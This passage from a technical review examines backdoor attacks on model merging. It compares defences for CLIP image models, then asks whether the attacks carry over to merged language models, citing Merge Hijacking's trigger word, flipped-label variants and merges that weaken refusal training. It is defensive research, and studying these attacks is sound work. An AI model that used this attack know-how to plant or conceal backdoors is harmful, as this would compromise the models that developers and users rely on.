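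The result also held for three other merging methods, with attack success rates of about 1%, and for ViT-L/14, where the rate fell from 85.01% to 0.89%. With two attackers in the same merge, their success rates fell to 0.68% on Cars196 and 9.84% on CIFAR10.

Mixed-feature training accounts for most of the reduction in the attack's success rate. The complete method lowered the rate to 1.13%, compared with 39.93% without mixed-feature training. Leaving out the 16-dimensional subspace instead gave 3.86% and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. The complete method also changed 14.83% of answers in the other tasks. Results vary between runs, and these figures for the complete method are somewhat worse than the headline figures for the same setting.

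LFPM's designers also tested it against an attack they built themselves, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and trains the malicious model to evade it. The attack's success rate was 2.38% against LFPM and between 18.14% and 99.20% against the rival defences. The designers apparently changed the malicious model but not the trigger. It would be a stronger test if an independent team tried several ways of evading the defence.

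### How the defences compare

The table covers the off-task attack on "Acura RL" where a result exists. Accuracy costs are in percentage points, averaged over the merged tasks.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Off-task result | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images and a list that includes the target class | Index 0.89 and 1.78; alarm above 2 | None |
| MM-BD | A list that includes the target class | p-value 0.71 and 0.42; alarm below 0.05 | None |
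| Scale-Up | Control over incoming images | Missed 49% and 27% of images with the trigger | None on the weights |
| Fine-pruning | Clean images | Did not stop the attack | – |
| Averaging with clean models | More models for the same task | Not tested | – |
| Subspace masking (DAM) | Unlabelled images from every task | No separate figure | About 0.7 (TrojViT) |
| Backdoor-vector subtraction (IBVS) | The pre-trained model and any labelled dataset | Success rate 98.42% to 64.18% | 20.8 |
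| LFPM | The pre-trained model and 10,000 labelled images | Success rate 98.42% to 0.49% | 5.0 |

*From Parameters to Feature Space* also tested three general methods for hardening or repairing a single model. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), which trains on adversarial images, left an attack success rate of 63.00%. SAM and PAM, which make a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, left 10.03% and 4.42%, but average accuracy fell to 40.55% and 46.72%. Both used the prompts from LFPM's first stage, so that stage accounts for part of their lower success rates.

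The defenses need a moderate amount of computing. LFPM took 1,152 seconds, about 19 minutes, and needed up to 10.9 GB of memory on a graphics card. IBVS took 13,357 seconds, about 3.7 hours, because the defender had to train two additional models. That contradicts the claim in *Backdoor Vectors* that IBVS has almost no overhead, although a defender could reuse the same vector for later merges from the same pre-trained model.

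### What a defender has to have, and what provenance can add

Anyone who merges models already has the pre-trained weights, and ImageNet is public, so LFPM's requirements are easy to meet. The defender also needs clean test images from the merged tasks to check how much the repair lowers accuracy, since the losses on EuroSAT and GTSRB were uneven. Choosing the blending strength is harder because the paper uses 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM, and a defender does not know which attack they face, if any.

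LFPM also treats the pre-trained model as a clean reference. That reference would be unreliable if an attacker had tampered with the model, as in *BadEncoder*. Checking that the pre-trained file matches the one its publisher released takes little effort and protects every later step.

Similar checks on the contributed models are less informative. A digital signature can show who uploaded a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest contributor can sign a backdoored model. A stronger check is to repeat the training with the contributor's data and recorded settings and compare the results, but this is impossible when the data is private. For a public dataset such as CIFAR100, the developer can fine-tune their own model instead of using a contributed one. The published defence experiments do not test any of these measures.

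Using models only from trusted contributors would keep out malicious weights, but it would not remove the inherent trigger, which needs no help from a contributor. A developer worried about manipulated images would therefore still have to test the merged model against patches optimised on the public pre-trained model.

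## Does the attack carry over to merged language models?

The definition of an off-task attack depends on class names, because the target class has to be on another contributor's list. A language model has no such list. It continues a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score,

$$\text{score}(v) = \langle h, u_v\rangle,$$

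where $h$ is the feature the network has computed from the text so far and $u_v$ is an output vector belonging to the token. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model normally share this vocabulary as well as their starting weights, so a merged language model can produce any answer that the attacker's model can. The attacker no longer has to guess which classes will appear in the merge.

### Two meanings of "off-task"

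Without classes to target, an attacker might want a task-independent trigger, which makes the merged model give a fixed answer whatever the task, or a capability takeover, in which the trigger corrupts a particular skill that another contributor supplied. Suppose the attacker contributes a maths model and someone else contributes a coding model. A task-independent trigger would make the merged model answer a request for code with a meaningless word, while a capability takeover would make it return working code that contains a flaw the attacker chose.

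In the image attack, the attacker picks a fixed target, "Acura RL", in advance. Because this is also a plausible answer in another contributor's task, users have no obvious reason to suspect a backdoor. A meaningless word in place of code, by contrast, makes the attack obvious immediately. Evidence that a trigger works on other contributors' tasks therefore does not show that the attacker can control the model's outputs on those tasks.

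### Success on tasks the attacker did not train

*Merge Hijacking* is the main test of the task-independent trigger. The attacker computes a backdoor vector (the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean one) on a mixture of four small text datasets. They sparsify this vector, scale it up and add it to the pre-trained weights, then fine-tune the result on the task they will advertise (the "surrogate task"). The trigger is the rare word "MG" and the fixed answer is "merging". Unlike the image attack, this one does not optimise the trigger.

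In the main experiments, the surrogate task is MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Honest contributors supply models for QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and for detecting hate speech in tweets. The attacker trains on neither task. The paper merges the three models with four methods: task arithmetic, DELLA, Model Breadcrumbs, which drops both the very large and the very small weight changes, and DARE, which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. The table gives the attack success rates on QNLI and hate speech detection, in per cent.

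| Merging method | Llama-3-8B, QNLI | Llama-3-8B, tweets | Qwen-7B, QNLI | Qwen-7B, tweets | Mistral-7B, QNLI | Mistral-7B, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 92.2 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| DARE | 94.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| DELLA | 96.8 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

These rates need no correction for chance because "merging" is not an answer to any of the tasks. BadNets, an ordinary backdoor, scored 0% in the same merges even though it worked on every input before merging. On Llama-3-8B, the attack lowered accuracy on the two untrained tasks by at most one percentage point. Accuracy on MRPC fell more, from 77.8% to 74.4% under task arithmetic.

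In every merge, the success rates on the untrained tasks are within 1.4 points of the rate on MRPC, as one would expect if the trigger's effect does not depend on the task. Success on those tasks rose from about 87% with one dataset in the attacker's initial training mixture to 100% with four. The variety of datasets seems to stop the backdoor from depending on the particular tasks the attacker had, as the random class names do for CLIP.

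Some of the numbers may be unreliable. The three Model Breadcrumbs figures (MRPC included) are identical for Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, which may be a copying error. In another experiment, where the attacker added the backdoor vector without enlarging it, the trigger worked on every QNLI and tweet input but on no MRPC input, even though the attacker's final training step included MRPC examples with the trigger. If that result is right, the attack was easier on other contributors' tasks than on the attacker's own, which the paper does not explain.

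The honest models were also a weak test of the attack, because each was trained on only 500 examples and only through LoRA. The paper tried a harder case by merging a malicious model with two publicly available maths models built on Llama 3.1-8B. The attack's success rate was 76.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and 81.2% on MRPC. These rates are still high, but they suggest that more thoroughly trained models resist the backdoor better.

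### Has anyone taken over another contributor's skill?

One experiment in *Merge Hijacking* resembles the example of the maths and coding models. The attacker trained on the maths dataset GSM8K, and the merge included a public model fine-tuned for writing code. The trigger succeeded on 97.4% of the maths problems and on 93.0% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. The backdoor did not reduce ordinary performance, as the backdoored merge solved 14% of the programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the clean merge.

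This shows that the trigger can disable a skill the attacker never trained, but not that the attacker can take over that skill. Success is still measured by the attacker's fixed output, which has nothing to do with programming. A test of a takeover would check whether the code still looked like a reasonable solution and had the intended flaw. It would also need a merge without the coding model, to see whether the attack depended on that model.

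A less prominent result, from a test of defences, comes closer. The paper replaced the fixed answer with a flipped label, so that the merged model gave a valid but wrong answer. The success rates were 95.8% on MRPC, 96.4% on QNLI and 95.8% on the tweets. A flipped label is a wrong answer within someone else's task, like "Acura RL" for a photograph of a BMW.

However, the paper assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the other tasks, and it doesn't explain how such an attacker could train the model to flip those tasks' labels. The model may have learned a general rule. The datasets in the attacker's mixture and the three merged tasks all have two possible answers, so "give the opposite answer" could carry over from one to another. That would be a task-independent trigger with a less conspicuous output. It would not let the attacker choose among 196 cars or pick a particular flaw in a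 program. Without an explanation of the training, the result is only weak evidence for a takeover.

The kind of output also affects how easily a defender can stop the attack. CLEANGEN, a defence that replaces suspicious tokens with those of a reference model, cut the success rate of the fixed-answer attack from 100% to 0%, but 70% to 72.4% of the label-flipping attacks still succeeded. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.8% to 56.8% on the tweets in the fixed-answer test. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the inputs, the fixed-answer attack still worked on 38% to 45% of them, because the rewriting sometimes kept the word "MG".

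### Which parts of the argument for images still apply

The common starting point carries over completely, because contributors to a merged language model fine-tune the same public weights. An attacker can therefore study those weights and know roughly what the merged weights will be.

The near-linear mixing of features probably carries over in part, though Zhou and colleagues did not test it on large language models. The bound in *From Parameters to Feature Space* allows larger deviations when the models are further apart, so small LoRA updates should help. Enlarging the malicious change, as *Merge Hijacking* does, should make the mixing less linear. Text generation adds another problem, because a small deviation that changes one token can also change the tokens after it.

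Language models have only a partial counterpart to CLIP's fixed class vectors. CLIP's frozen text encoder gives "Acura RL" one vector that no contributor can change. In a language model, the output vectors $u_v$ are ordinary weights that contributors may fine-tune. If they do, the merged model's scores include products of one contributor's features with another's output vectors, a combination that nobody trained. LoRA usually leaves the output vectors unchanged, but *Merge Hijacking* does not report which layers its fine-tuning changed.

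If the output vectors stay fixed and the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the features that lead to a given next token form a convex region, for the same reason as in CLIP. For the model to produce a fixed answer of several tokens, the features at each step must lie in the region for that step's token. If the features at every step mix linearly, and the model gives the answer both without the attacker's changes and with them at full strength, it will also give the answer at the coefficients in between. So the argument for images can carry over to a fixed answer, under these strong assumptions.

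The attack can fail for a target such as "any wrong answer", because many different outputs count as success and the regions that produce them need not form a convex set together. Take three tokens with invented output vectors, $u_7 = (1, 0)$, $u_8 = (0.8, 0.8)$ and $u_9 = (0, 1)$, and suppose 8 is the correct answer. The feature $(1, 0)$ gives scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, so the model answers 7 and the attack succeeds. It also succeeds with the feature $(0, 1)$, which makes the model answer 9. But the feature halfway between them, $(0.5, 0.5)$, gives scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so the model answers 8 and the attack fails. An attacker who wants flawed code faces this problem on a much larger scale, since no single vector represents "flawed code".

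### The proposal for text that nobody has tested

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their two-stage attack could work on text generation, arguing that features mix in a similar way across applications of merging. They left the experiment for future work. The attacker would first look for a trigger that makes the merge of honest models produce a chosen output for any sentence containing it, and would then train their own model to respond to the same trigger. The trigger would be task-independent, since the chosen output is the same for every sentence.

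The first stage would be harder with text than with images, because an attacker can adjust the colours of a patch in tiny steps but has to choose text from a fixed set of words. It is unknown whether a short piece of text could do to a merged language model what the patch does to a CLIP model.

*Merge Hijacking* included BadMerging as a baseline and reported a 0% success rate on all three language models, but this was not a test of the proposal. The baseline used the plain word "MG" instead of an optimised trigger, on the grounds that the attacker's model always takes part in the merge. But the optimised trigger is meant to help when the attacker's model takes part with a small coefficient, which is the normal situation. The baseline also scored 0% before merging, so the training had not created a working backdoor, and the result can't show whether merging would have removed one. The paper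 suggests that the feature-interpolation loss doesn't suit language models, which is possible, but a fault in the adaptation would also produce a 0% success rate.

LoBAM did better as a baseline. When the attacker enlarged the malicious change by a factor of 3.5, the fixed answer appeared on every triggered input in all three language models, including inputs from untrained tasks. But for Llama-3-8B, the uploaded model then had 0% accuracy on its advertised task, so nobody would have chosen it. Enlarging the malicious weights thus works on text as well as images, though LoBAM's version does not meet the utility goal.

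### Image models with separate output layers

The dependence on a shared output space also matters for images. Many image classifiers have no text encoder, so each contributor trains an output layer for their own task. The developer merges the visual encoders but keeps the output layers separate. The score for class $c$ in task $i$ is $\langle V_{\text{merged}}(x), w^{(i)}_c\rangle$, where the vector $w^{(i)}_c$ comes from contributor $i$'s private training.

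The region belonging to "Acura RL" is still convex, since the scores are still inner products with fixed vectors. But the class name no longer determines the vector, so the attacker can't locate the region using either the name or a list of random class names. The off-task attack as Zhang and colleagues describe it therefore cannot run in this setting without a replacement for the text vectors.

Photographs of the target class might provide one, as the reference pictures did in *BadEncoder*. But there the customers trained their classifiers on the attacker's encoder. In a merge, the honest contributor trained the output layer on a different encoder, and merging also changes the features of the reference pictures. An attacker may be able to download the output layer if its owner has published it along with the weights, but that is more than Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker knows. They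 tested only CLIP-style models, so it is unclear how much protection separate output layers give.

### Other work from 2025 and 2026

A brief search of preprints up to October 2026 found no attack outside CLIP-style image classification in which one contributor takes over a specific task or skill that someone else supplied. Such work may exist, but the related papers the search found study different problems.

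In *BADTV*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built task vectors whose backdoors survive whether a developer adds the vector to gain a skill or subtracts it to remove one. They tested image models and five language models, including Llama 3-8B and Phi-4-14B. The attack is on-task because the target class belongs to the attacker's own task.

Two papers from 2026 use merging to weaken the safety training that makes language models refuse harmful requests. Neither tests the takeover of a skill that one contributor added, because all the models in such a merge already share the refusal behaviour. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) uses several specially prepared models, so the attacker is not a single contributor. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, need only one malicious model, whose backdoor stays inactive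 until someone merges it. They also describe earlier attacks on merging as aimed mainly at misclassification or fixed outputs.

Language models with different vocabularies don't share an output space, and developers often have to transplant one model's vocabulary into another before they can merge the weights. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack on that step in which the attacker tampers only with the donor model's vocabulary. The attack requires no malicious change to the merged weights, so the paper doesn't show whether a backdoor in those weights can affect another contributor's task.
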